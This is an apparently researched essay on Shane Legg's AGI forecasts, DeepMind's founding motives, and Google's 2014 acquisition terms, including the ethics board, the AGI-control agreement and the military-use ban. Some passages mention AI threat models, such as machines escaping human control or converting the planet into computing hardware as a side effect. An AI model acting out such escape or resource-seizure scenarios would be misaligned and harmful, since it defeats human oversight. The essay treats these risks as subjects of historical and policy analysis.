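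The word "minimal" was new to the forecast, but Legg had defined plain "AGI" in almost the same terms for Patel in 2023 and outlined a similar test. It is less certain that he had the same thing in mind in 2009 and 2011. He wrote then of "roughly human level" AGI without defining it, and he told Kruel that the term was vague. The closest he came to a test was saying he thought human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw sensory input and carry its understanding from one to another.

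Legg's expectations of what human-level AI would do have changed more than his definition of it. He told Patel that it would transform the economy. Two years later he said that minimal AGI wouldn't necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person isn't an Einstein or a Mozart.

Legg most likely meant roughly minimal AGI all along, since he treats the two forecasts as one and "roughly human level" suggests an ordinary person more than a genius. But he chose the precise target after making the prediction, and he chose an easy version of it. If the 2011 forecast was about full AGI, his recent view implies a date between about 2031 and 2034, which is later than his old mean but inside both ranges he gave in 2011.

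Hassabis appears to expect a more demanding kind of AGI sooner. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Kanchwala reported that he put AGI two to three years away and defined it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which sounds closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI.

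### AI capabilities in late 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. 凤凰网 reported that Legg disagreed. He found the models impressive but didn't think they met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. In 2009 Legg had expected sceptics to deny AGI when it came. He now denies that it has arrived, though he is applying a standard that he set out before Astra existed.

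The models have since done things that few living people could. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days that November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

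None of this would establish minimal AGI under Legg's test, because a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis still fails if it can't do something that most people can. In December 2025 he listed several such gaps. Models were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as someone does in a new job, and at some visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. He also warned that people's ideas of what AI can't do are often a year out of date, and his own list may now be out of date too.

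Legg described minimal AGI as the first stage and exceptional achievement as a later one. In mathematics, however, AI has already produced exceptional achievements, while he thinks minimal AGI is still ahead. If that pattern holds, the first system to pass his test will already be far beyond most people in many fields, and full AGI could follow in less than three to six years. AI could also become dangerous before it meets his definition of AGI, because a system that still misjudges the size of a car might be able to design a pathogen.

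### Combining the forecast with the extinction figures

Some readers may want to multiply Legg's forecast by his extinction figures. With his 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and the 5% and 50% he gave Kruel, the products are:

- 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%
- 0.9 × 50% = 45%

Legg answered the two questions separately and never gave a combined 4.5% to 45% chance of extinction from AI. That calculation leaves out the conditions attached to each answer, such as the AI being badly made.

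The multiplication also works only if the danger is the same whenever human-level AI arrives. Legg had reason to doubt this, because he thought safety work needed time and that if people became alarmed late, an arms race could start. As an invented example, suppose the risk were 50% for AI that arrived by 2028 and 5% for AI that arrived between 2028 and 2050. His June forecast gives those periods probabilities of 50% and 40%, so the total would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.4 × 5%, or 27%. Legg himself said nothing about how the risk would change over time.

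The 4.5% to 45% range is wide almost entirely because of Legg's uncertainty about extinction. Using the December curve, which puts the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at over 99%, would raise the range only to about 5% to 50%. The forecast matters more for when the danger would come. By the same crude arithmetic, human-level AI built by 2028 would account for more than half of the risk up to 2050, or 2.5 of the 4.5 percentage points at the low end and 25 of the 45 at the high end.

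## Recollections of why DeepMind was founded

Legg's early writings contain an argument for having careful people build AGI first, but they don't show that he and his co-founders started DeepMind for that reason. Most of the evidence about their motives, especially Hassabis's and Suleyman's, comes from what the founders and their investors said years later.

The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis and also interviewed his rivals, academic mentors, business partners and "estranged cofounder" (presumably Suleyman).

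### How far to trust the biography

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for thirty hours, so he had time to return to a subject and notice inconsistencies. His other interviewees could correct Hassabis about meetings, money and dates, but were much less able to correct him about what he privately thought in 2009.

The timing of the interviews is a bigger problem. In at least one, around the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." By then newspapers were discussing human extinction, and DeepMind was losing ground to companies that released products sooner. A founder in that position has a reason, even if he is sincere, to remember himself as the careful one who never wanted a race.

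The book may also be too kind to its subject. Millicosm's *Book Review* complains that Mallaby blames Google for DeepMind's setbacks and lets Hassabis off lightly. For example, the reviewer says, Hassabis's video game company demonstrated an unfinished game on unusually powerful machines, and Mallaby refuses to connect this with misleading demonstrations at Google DeepMind years later. Mallaby also makes a small slip, calling Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the Future of Life Institute, which is a different organisation.

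None of this gives much reason to doubt the book's account of who met whom, and the book is good evidence of how Hassabis now explains himself. But its account of what he believed in 2010 needs support from documents written at the time.

### The 2009 lecture

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis and Legg bonded in 2009 at a lecture in which Legg warned that superintelligent machines might subjugate or annihilate humans. Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in the interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that he found it "stunning" that the two scientific founders of an AI laboratory had met at "a safety lecture".

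Legg's Halloween talk at Birkbeck College is an obvious candidate. Birkbeck is a few minutes' walk from University College London, where he and Hassabis worked, but there is no confirmation that Hassabis was in the audience of 50. Legg may have given a similar talk elsewhere. Still, Wood published his report of the Birkbeck talk two days after it, so we know Legg was warning the public about superintelligence in 2009.

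If the lecture was at Birkbeck, calling it a "safety lecture" is misleading. By Wood's account, Legg spent about 100 minutes on the first 30 or so slides, which dealt with algorithms. One example was MC-AIXI, a program based on the theory in his thesis. It had learned noughts and crosses, mazes and simple computer games such as *Pac-Man* without being given good strategies. The next dozen slides covered topics including how the brain learns from reward, and the nightmare scenario came on the last one.

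Hassabis was a game designer turned neuroscientist, and he would have found most of such a talk interesting even if he had no fear of AI. DeepMind's first famous program learned to play Atari games. The two men may have bonded over the danger, as Mallaby says, but they could just as easily have bonded over finding someone else who thought AGI was feasible and had similar ideas about how to build it.

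### Thiel and the Singularity Summit

The founders looked for money among people who already took AGI seriously. According to Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference on advanced AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who became DeepMind's first major investor. The dates are consistent with this account, since Hassabis spoke in San Francisco in August 2010, three months before DeepMind's founding. Legg had been arguing with Yudkowsky online since at least 2008.

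It was odd for Yudkowsky to make this introduction, because the Institute believed that whoever built advanced AGI would probably end the human race, according to Goertzel's summary on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben (2010). Yudkowsky may have hoped to influence the founders, or he may simply have been polite, so the introduction doesn't show that he approved of their plan.

Thiel's investment is not much evidence of a fear of extinction either. In Mallaby's account, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because betting on AGI was contrarian, and by late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who wanted careful people to develop AGI would have had more reason to keep investing as competitors arrived.

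### Tallinn's motive

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). The idea was that founders who could raise money from worried investors would depend less on people who wanted quick returns.

Tallinn has said that his fund missed DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, so it can't have displaced much of other investors' money. He probably had more influence as a director, a position that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* confirms he held.

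The sources disagree about when Tallinn became afraid of AI. Fortune (2020) reported that investing in DeepMind first made him worry that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. If so, he did not invest because of that worry. But Semafor reported that he had been a sceptic until March 2009, when he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. He also told the online magazine Edge that Yudkowsky's writings had drawn him in, and in April 2026 he said the same to the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu, in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*. The last three accounts all come from Tallinn himself, so their agreement is weak evidence.

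A document from the time is more helpful. In May 2011, Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed whether a powerful AI could be made safe by having it answer questions without acting on the answers (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky saw no reason this couldn't be done. Tallinn replied that the machine might do the damage while working out an answer, for instance by turning the whole planet into computing hardware. He said people had to be sure a powerful AGI program would have no harmful side effects before they let it loose.

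Tallinn told Hsu that he had known Hassabis since about 2011. He therefore had a detailed view of the danger around the time they met, and Fortune probably has the order of events wrong.

Tallinn's standard was also stricter than Legg thought researchers could meet. A month later, Legg told Kruel that researchers would struggle to make AGI safe before they understood how it worked. Tallinn backed the company anyway and came to trust people like its founders. Some six years after meeting Yudkowsky, he told Edge that long contact with AI developers had made him calmer, because he knew they were well-meaning and had integrity.

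By April 2023 he thought his strategy had failed. He complained to Semafor of a "dissonance" between being privately concerned and publicly avoiding any step that would address the problem. He was disappointed that the labs he had funded had not signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. As a former DeepMind board member, he was well placed to testify that industry leaders were worried in private, but he was talking about several companies and didn't name Hassabis or Legg.

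### Musk and the Mars conversation

Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about AI. They met in 2012 at a conference that Thiel had organised, according to The News International's *Elon Musk*, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. According to Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

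Business Insider, summarising a *New York Times* article, gives a slightly different version, in which Hassabis pointed out that Musk's plan would work only if AI didn't go to Mars too. Both versions seem to rely at least partly on Hassabis, so they don't confirm each other.

Earlier evidence of Musk's motive comes from 2014, when the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd, in *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, quoted him as saying that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them in case of "scary outcomes", and not to make money. Google had already bought DeepMind over his objections, so this too was a recollection, but it is better evidence than what he said later. In April 2026 he was trying to win a lawsuit against OpenAI, a company he had co-founded and fallen out with. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports him saying that he had talked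 to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety.

If the Mars story is true, Hassabis was describing AI as a threat to humanity's survival more than ten years before he signed the 2023 statement. We can't tell from the story how likely he thought the threat was. He was also trying to raise money from Musk, who was preoccupied with humanity's survival, and the warning gave Musk a reason to buy a stake.

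### What each founder wanted

Legg was the founder who had written about his fear of superintelligence. Hassabis told Mallaby that his "true reason" for building AI was to draw closer to "what might be called God", meaning whatever intelligence might have designed the world. Mallaby concludes that Hassabis's goal was scientific enlightenment, not money or power. Mounk picks out a related theme of the book, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the thrill of discovery is hard to resist even for someone worried about where it will lead.

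If Hassabis's explanation is accurate, he would have wanted to build AGI even if it were harmless, and the danger mainly affected how he hoped to build it. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity Summit crowd but shared its belief in a "singleton", here meaning a single AGI project without serious rivals. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work on safe superintelligence. His models were the Manhattan Project and *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a gifted boy trains on a space station and leads a team of prodigies to save humanity.

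Tallinn described a version of the plan that allowed for competitors. He told Hsu that Hassabis's strategy had been to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the lead to make AI safer.

Suppose the leading team needs 18 months of safety work before it finishes AGI. With a 24-month lead, it can do the work and still finish six months ahead, but with a six-month lead, it must skip 12 months of the work or let a rival finish first. Only the lead over the closest rival counts, so one fast newcomer can ruin the plan. In Tallinn's view, this is roughly what happened once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Talent and ideas moved between the companies, which kept any of them from getting far ahead. Seclusion might have slowed that movement, but only among researchers who agreed to join.

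The plan also fits badly with what Legg was saying in 2009. His Halloween scenario assumed many separate groups. In his blog post on funding AGI, he criticised the Singularity Institute's preference for one centrally coordinated project as "betting on one horse". Hassabis's plan dropped the Institute's demand for provable safety but still depended on one project.

No document from 2010 to 2013 has been found in which Hassabis sets out the single-team plan. The main sources are Mallaby and Tallinn, who both described it in 2026. Tallinn had sat on the company's board, but he spoke after the biography appeared, so his account may not be fully independent of it. Hassabis probably hoped for something like this, but it is uncertain how firmly he planned for it before 2014.

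The reviewer Millicosm doubts that Hassabis ever acted as if superintelligence were near. Millicosm argues that a leader who believed that would have put more effort into automated coding assistants than quantum chemistry, and wouldn't have spent DeepMind's time and political capital on hospital pagers. This is reasonable evidence about how soon Hassabis expected AGI, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous he thought it would be. Someone who shared Legg's forecast of 2028 could have thought AGI extremely dangerous and still believed there was time to work on chemistry.

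Suleyman, who joined after a pitch over a game of poker (tianpan.co, 2026), had more immediate concerns. In Mallaby's biography, he worries about social harm and corporate power. Millicosm says that he never believed in superintelligence, and that while his colleagues talked about radical life extension and protein folding, he talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers.

A company that controlled a very capable AI could put millions of people out of work, or gain power over governments, without killing anyone. So Suleyman had good reason to want outside control of AGI even if he gave extinction little thought, and all three founders could ask for the same safeguards while fearing different things.

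### The argument for building what one fears

At the end of his report on the Halloween talk, Wood considered two responses to Legg's scenario: shifting AI research towards safety and hoping that AGI would take longer. He thought the first would be very hard because so many groups worked independently, and the second reckless. DeepMind's founders chose a third response and tried to build AGI themselves.

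One reason for doing so is that safety may require hands-on knowledge, as Legg told Kruel in 2011. This supports working closely with advanced systems, but it doesn't by itself justify trying to build AGI first. Researchers could study other people's systems instead, though in 2010 few groups were building anything that resembled AGI.

The other reason is that AGI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful people to get there first. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if a careless team builds the first AGI and 20% if a careful team does, and that a careful team that enters the race has a 30% chance of winning. (All of these figures are invented.) If it stays out, the risk is 50%. If it enters, the risk is:

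0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%

Entering lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, which is the chance of winning (0.3) multiplied by the difference that care makes (50 − 20).

The calculation assumes that somebody will certainly build AGI. If there were a 20% chance that nobody would build it without the careful team, the risk without that team would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If the team's entry then made AGI certain, entering would slightly increase the risk. The benefit also depends on the founders judging their own carefulness correctly. If the risk from their "careful" team were really 40%, entering would lower the risk by only 3 points in the original example.

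### Does each careful entrant speed up the race?

The calculation also leaves out a new team's effect on its competitors. They may learn what works from its results, and its fundraising may persuade investors to back other teams. Everyone would then have less time to work on safety. If the hurry raised the risk of extinction by more than 9 percentage points, whoever won, the careful team would have made extinction more likely by entering.

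People were already worried about an AGI arms race while DeepMind was a small start-up. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* outlined what might follow from a $15 million investment in Vicarious, another AI company, by backers including Thiel's firm Founders Fund. In its hypothetical scenario, the investment led to $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that went to basic AGI research, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work. The scenario shows how a small investment could have a much larger effect through imitation than through the work it paid for directly.

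Imitators did follow, and many of them considered themselves careful. Mallaby told Mounk that Musk and Sam Altman first discussed OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Anyone who believes they are more careful than the current leader will find the argument for entering appealing, whether or not they are right. Each new company that enters for this reason makes it harder for any company to keep a comfortable lead. Tallinn felt this concern when he led Anthropic's first major funding round. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation".

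Tallinn answers critics of his investments by saying that AI would have advanced nearly as fast without his money, because prominent founders have no trouble finding investors. This is plausible for Anthropic, which began in 2021, but much less so for DeepMind. According to Millicosm, Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California before Google bought the company, and Thiel either couldn't or wouldn't provide what it needed. DeepMind's early backers probably helped it grow faster.

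A better defence of DeepMind is that others would have started a race without it. In 2012, with no involvement from DeepMind, Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that was unusually good at recognising images. Large companies then began competing for the few people who understood the technique. If worried researchers had stayed out of the field, they might have delayed AGI slightly and left its development to people who cared less about the danger.

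DeepMind could still have sped up the race, and OpenAI's origins suggest that it did. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what Musk, Altman and Google would have done without DeepMind. Even a modest effect was a serious problem for Hassabis's plan, because he needed DeepMind to advance quickly enough to build a long lead, and its success gave others a reason to catch up.

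## The safety and ethics terms of Google's 2014 purchase

Hassabis hoped to build a long lead over every rival, which would take more money and computing power than a small London company could easily get. On 26 January 2014, Google said it had agreed to buy DeepMind. The founders reportedly made the sale conditional on limits on how Google could use their technology. Those conditions may be the best evidence of what the founders feared at the time, because they negotiated in private and had other possible buyers.

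### The rival bids and the price

Facebook wanted DeepMind too, as Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, for the technology news site The Information.

Musk tried to stop the sale. According to Isaacson's biography of him, summarised in Fortune (2023), Musk argued at his 2013 birthday party with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive, over whether AI could replace humans. In Business Insider's summary, Page thought the distinction between humans and machines was unimportant, and said that if machines overtook people, they might be the next phase of evolution. Musk then told Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". He and Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves, but their bid never reached the company's board.

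If this is accurate, Hassabis sold to a company run by Page, who was relaxed about machines replacing people, after a warning from Musk, who was worried about it. That is weak evidence against fear of extinction as the deciding motive. But Musk and Page later fell out, and the account of Page's opinions seems to come mainly from Musk's side. Musk also never made the founders a firm offer. If Page's opinions did worry them, they had an extra reason to ask for safeguards.

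Google declined to give a price. The technology news site *Re/code* put it at $400 million, according to Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014), while Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* gave roughly $500 million. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* in 2019, gave $600 million. The Guardian reported £400 million, or about $660 million at the time. The figures may differ partly because some reporters included payments that depended on the founders and early employees staying for several years, while others left them out.

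Hodson wrote that Hassabis didn't need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. This is hard to reconcile with Millicosm's account, in which Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money. Both could be true if DeepMind had enough money for the next year or two but far too little to reach AGI. Google could offer steady funding, a lot of computing power and, in Page, a chief executive who had said he built Google to found an AI company. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating, and expected DeepMind to gain all this while remaining a separate organisation in London.

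In Tallinn's account, safety played a larger part in the decision. He told The Guardian in 2017 that, as far as he knew, Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". He said DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee the company's work.

If Tallinn was right, the founders gave up money for oversight, which is much better evidence of concern than talking about it. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's shares were probably worth about £100 million, so a rival offer 10% higher would have brought him about £10 million more. But Tallinn said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations, and he didn't give the size of the better offer. Published estimates of Google's own price also differ by more than $250 million, so outsiders can't calculate how much the founders gave up. They may also have accepted less in exchange for computing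 power or independence, which would have been useful for building AGI even if they had thought it harmless.

### The ethics and safety board

Google's promise to set up an ethics and safety board is the best-documented condition of the sale. The companies did not announce it, and the public learned of it through a leak to Efrati. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed, including Hassabis, who did so on the record in January 2016 when a Guardian reporter asked about it at a press conference on AlphaGo. There is little doubt that Google made the promise, because Hassabis had no reason to invent a board that people would keep asking him about.

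The board's powers are much less clear. The Guardian described its purpose as ensuring that Google did not abuse the technology. Tallinn said it would "oversee and consult" on DeepMind's work, which could mean anything from a veto to occasional advice. Hassabis called it an internal board and said its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. A year later, a spokesperson said DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI, and that getting them up to speed took a lot of time.

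A board that is still learning the subject can't provide much oversight. That may not have troubled the founders if they thought AGI was more than ten years away, as Legg's forecast implied. But they had secured a promise of a board before anyone had publicly settled who would sit on it or what it could forbid.

### The agreement on control of AGI

In 2019, Hodson reported a much stronger condition. He wrote that in the year before the purchase, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drafted. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever the company created it. It also prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

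Some retellings reversed Hodson's report and claimed that Google would take over any AGI as soon as DeepMind built it. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* is right that control would not go to Google, but it simplifies the arrangement. Hodson wrote that control would go to the board, so DeepMind would keep it only if its own people have a majority there. Another of his sources said that all three founders were members, but the number of other members is unknown.

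The evidence for the agreement is weaker than the evidence for the board. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but he attributed the contract to one "person familiar with the transaction", who told him that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was not a cosmetic concession. Someone close to the deal would know the terms, but might also want to make them sound strong. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions, and said only that ethics oversight and governance had been a priority "from the earliest days". The name of the contract and the detail about the barristers make it likely that a document of this kind existed, but the claim that it would have held up against Google is only the source's opinion.

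There are two reasons to doubt that it would have. The first is that somebody would have to decide when the agreement applied. AGI has no agreed threshold, as shown by the 2026 disagreement over whether it had arrived. A contract that hands over control of AGI therefore depends on how it defines AGI and how it settles disputes about whether a system qualifies. If Google could decide that question, it could postpone the handover indefinitely by saying that each new system fell short.

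Google owned DeepMind once the sale was complete, so if the contract was between the two companies, Google controlled both parties to it and might have been able to persuade or replace the people who could enforce it. A promise to the founders personally, as the sellers, would be stronger, because they could sue over it even after losing control of the company, though they could also give it up in exchange for something else. Hodson described the contract as one between "both parties", which leaves open whether the founders had rights of their own.

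The founders themselves may have had doubts, since they began asking Google for semi-independence in 2015, the year after the sale.

### The dispute over secrecy

Neither company has published the contract, the board's membership or its powers. Criticism began within days of the sale. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what DeepMind was "so worried about" that it had insisted on the board. They wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also suggested a possible link to the seven robotics companies Google had bought the previous December, one of which had US military contracts, but acknowledged that Google might only want to improve its search engine. As professional ethicists, they disliked having to guess, but thought gossip was natural in an "information-vacuum".

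They had a point, because what the board could usefully do depended on the danger it was meant to prevent. Doctors and privacy lawyers would be useful for reviewing medical products, but much less useful for judging whether a machine might escape human control.

The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times in the three years after the sale and received one on-the-record answer, from Hassabis at the AlphaGo press conference. He had said a little more a few months earlier in Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet*, explaining that there was a lot of scrutiny and that he wanted "a calm, collected debate first". He added that DeepMind would reveal "at some point" who the members were and what they were discussing. The members' names were still not public when Hodson wrote about the board in 2019.

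Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity, defended the board's silence. He told The Guardian that the board was meant to deal with long-term issues, so doing the work well was probably more important than doing it quickly. He said he couldn't think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions ethically and safely.

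Bostrom's argument justifies a slow start but not keeping the names secret, since a board can start slowly even if its members are publicly known. He also said he didn't know what setting up the board involved inside Google's parent company. Hassabis's reason was better, because members who expect calls from reporters may avoid saying anything alarming, and an outsider may be reluctant to join a board that newspapers are comparing to science fiction.

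But that reason for secrecy gets weaker with time, and DeepMind itself showed that a board could work openly. It set up a separate panel for its health projects, named the members, and told them they could speak freely about what they saw. That panel first met in June 2016, while the older board was still anonymous. Secrecy also made the promise hard to enforce. If outsiders don't know what a board can forbid, they can't tell when the company has ignored it, and the founders lose the help of public pressure.

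### The bar on military use

Hassabis is the main source for the promise that Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 over its military work, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement specified that nothing coming out of DeepMind would serve "military or intelligence purposes". Hassabis also promised an audience in late 2015 that he would not allow military applications. When an interviewer reminded him in April 2025 that he had signed a contract to this effect, he did not dispute it (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025).

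The evidence for the military term is stronger than for the agreement on AGI, because a person who negotiated the military term has described it under his own name. Its exact scope is still uncertain, because Perrigo wrote of "military or weapons purposes", which is narrower than the wording Turner quotes. If a spy agency used DeepMind's software to translate intercepted phone calls, that would break a rule against intelligence work but might not break one that covered only weapons and armed forces.

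Google and DeepMind's later commitments were narrower still.

| Year | Commitment | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Term of the sale, as Hassabis described it | Any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Taking part in or supporting weapons that pick and attack targets without human intervention |
| 2018 | Google's AI principles | AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people, and for surveillance that violates international norms |
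| 2025 | Google's revised AI principles | Neither weapons nor surveillance as a category |
| 2026 | Google's contract with the US Department of War | Nothing that Google can enforce, according to press reports |

DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg all signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. According to Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), all of the company's co-founders signed it. The pledge gives two reasons for a ban, neither of which depends on a machine turning against its makers. The first is that machines should not make decisions to kill for which nobody is responsible, and the second is that such weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual".

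The ban on military use began to narrow well before 2025. A program that planned an army's supply routes would have broken the 2014 term, but not the pledge or Google's 2018 principles. DeepMind may have kept its stricter rule for its own technology after 2018, but such a rule is hard to maintain once the parent company sells the same models to everyone. By the time Perrigo interviewed Hassabis, Google was selling the armed forces of the United States and Israel services that included DeepMind's AI.

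On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced Google's new principles. He explained the change a few days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that large language models were no longer in the hands of a few companies and that many were now "commoditized". He also thought that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to, such as in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but said it was "just a reality" that some countries were building them.

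His point about availability is reasonable for models that armies can get elsewhere. If an army can download a model almost as good as Google's, Google's refusal to sell won't keep AI out of that army. The point is much weaker for the most capable models, which armies can't get elsewhere and would pay most for. Hassabis accepted a version of this distinction when he told Perrigo that DeepMind would do specialised work only where it was among the best in the world. He used it to argue for helping with defence, but someone worried about misuse could equally use it to argue for withholding the best models.

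Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so, and that "nothing's changed about our principles". In his view, the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objected that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, so the two statements couldn't both be true.

Turner is right about the commitments. A ban on weapons excludes even useful ones, while a rule about weighing benefits against harms allows any weapon whose benefits are judged to outweigh its harms. If Google judged that a targeting system would do 10 units of good and 3 of harm, it would have to refuse under the old principles but may accept under the new ones. Hassabis could still sincerely believe that his underlying values were the same and that the ban had only been a way of applying them in safer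 times. But outsiders could check whether Google kept to its public ban, and they can't check how Hassabis weighs benefits against harms.

In 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, told AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and internal oversight and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they passed him to more junior colleagues and never gave him an answer.

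News of Google's contract broke on 27 April. According to press reports quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the contract allowed "any lawful government purpose" and required Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The parties agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations. On 1 May, the department named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

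Turner says the contract contains no binding limits. He campaigned against it, but the wording he quotes supports him, because a customer can ignore "should not" if the supplier has no right to stop it. However, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after reaching the next stage. That fits Hassabis's continued opposition to autonomous weapons, although Google may have had commercial reasons.

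It is unclear how Google got from the 2014 ban on military use to the 2026 contract. Perrigo noted that DeepMind had "restructured" since the sale, which may have ended the ban or made it irrelevant. The founders may also have agreed to waive it. Hassabis had described the ban more plainly and promised it more publicly than any other condition, but it didn't last. The evidence for the promise about AGI is weaker, and Google would have far more to gain by escaping it.

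### Extinction or misuse?

A fear of misuse easily explains the military term. Someone whose main fear was that AGI would escape human control would gain little from it, because a machine built to design medicines or run an office could escape too. The term might help indirectly by making governments less likely to race each other to build AGI, a danger Legg had described in 2011. But preventing a race would have required keeping the technology from spreading at all, and the founders sold it to one of the world's largest companies.

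The board's reported purpose, to prevent abuse, also suggests a concern about misuse, though people who feared extinction could have described the board in the same way. Tallinn, for example, had been arguing since at least 2011 that a powerful AGI might destroy the planet as a side effect of its work. But when The Guardian asked him why the board mattered, he gave the example of an arms race in autonomous weapons "where AI would be literally killing people", which newspaper readers in 2017 would have found much easier to take seriously.

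The agreement on AGI fits a fear of extinction better. A board that controlled the technology could refuse to switch a system on, or delay it for testing, even if that cost Google money. But the agreement also fits a fear that one company would become too powerful, or founders' ordinary wish to keep control of what they have built. Hodson described no duty to test a system before running it, and no condition under which the board would have to stop. People who thought the machine itself was the danger would be the most likely to ask for those terms. Nobody outside has seen the contract, so it may include them.

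The answer therefore depends heavily on how far one trusts Hodson's source. As an invented example, suppose that founders who feared only misuse would demand a military ban 60% of the time and board control of AGI 30% of the time, and that founders who feared only extinction would demand them 20% and 60% of the time. The military ban is then 3 to 1 evidence that the founders feared misuse, and the AGI agreement is 2 to 1 evidence that they feared extinction. If the two demands are otherwise independent, together they are 1.5 to 1 evidence for misuse. An observer who started undecided would put the chance that the founders feared misuse at 60%, or at 75% without the agreement.

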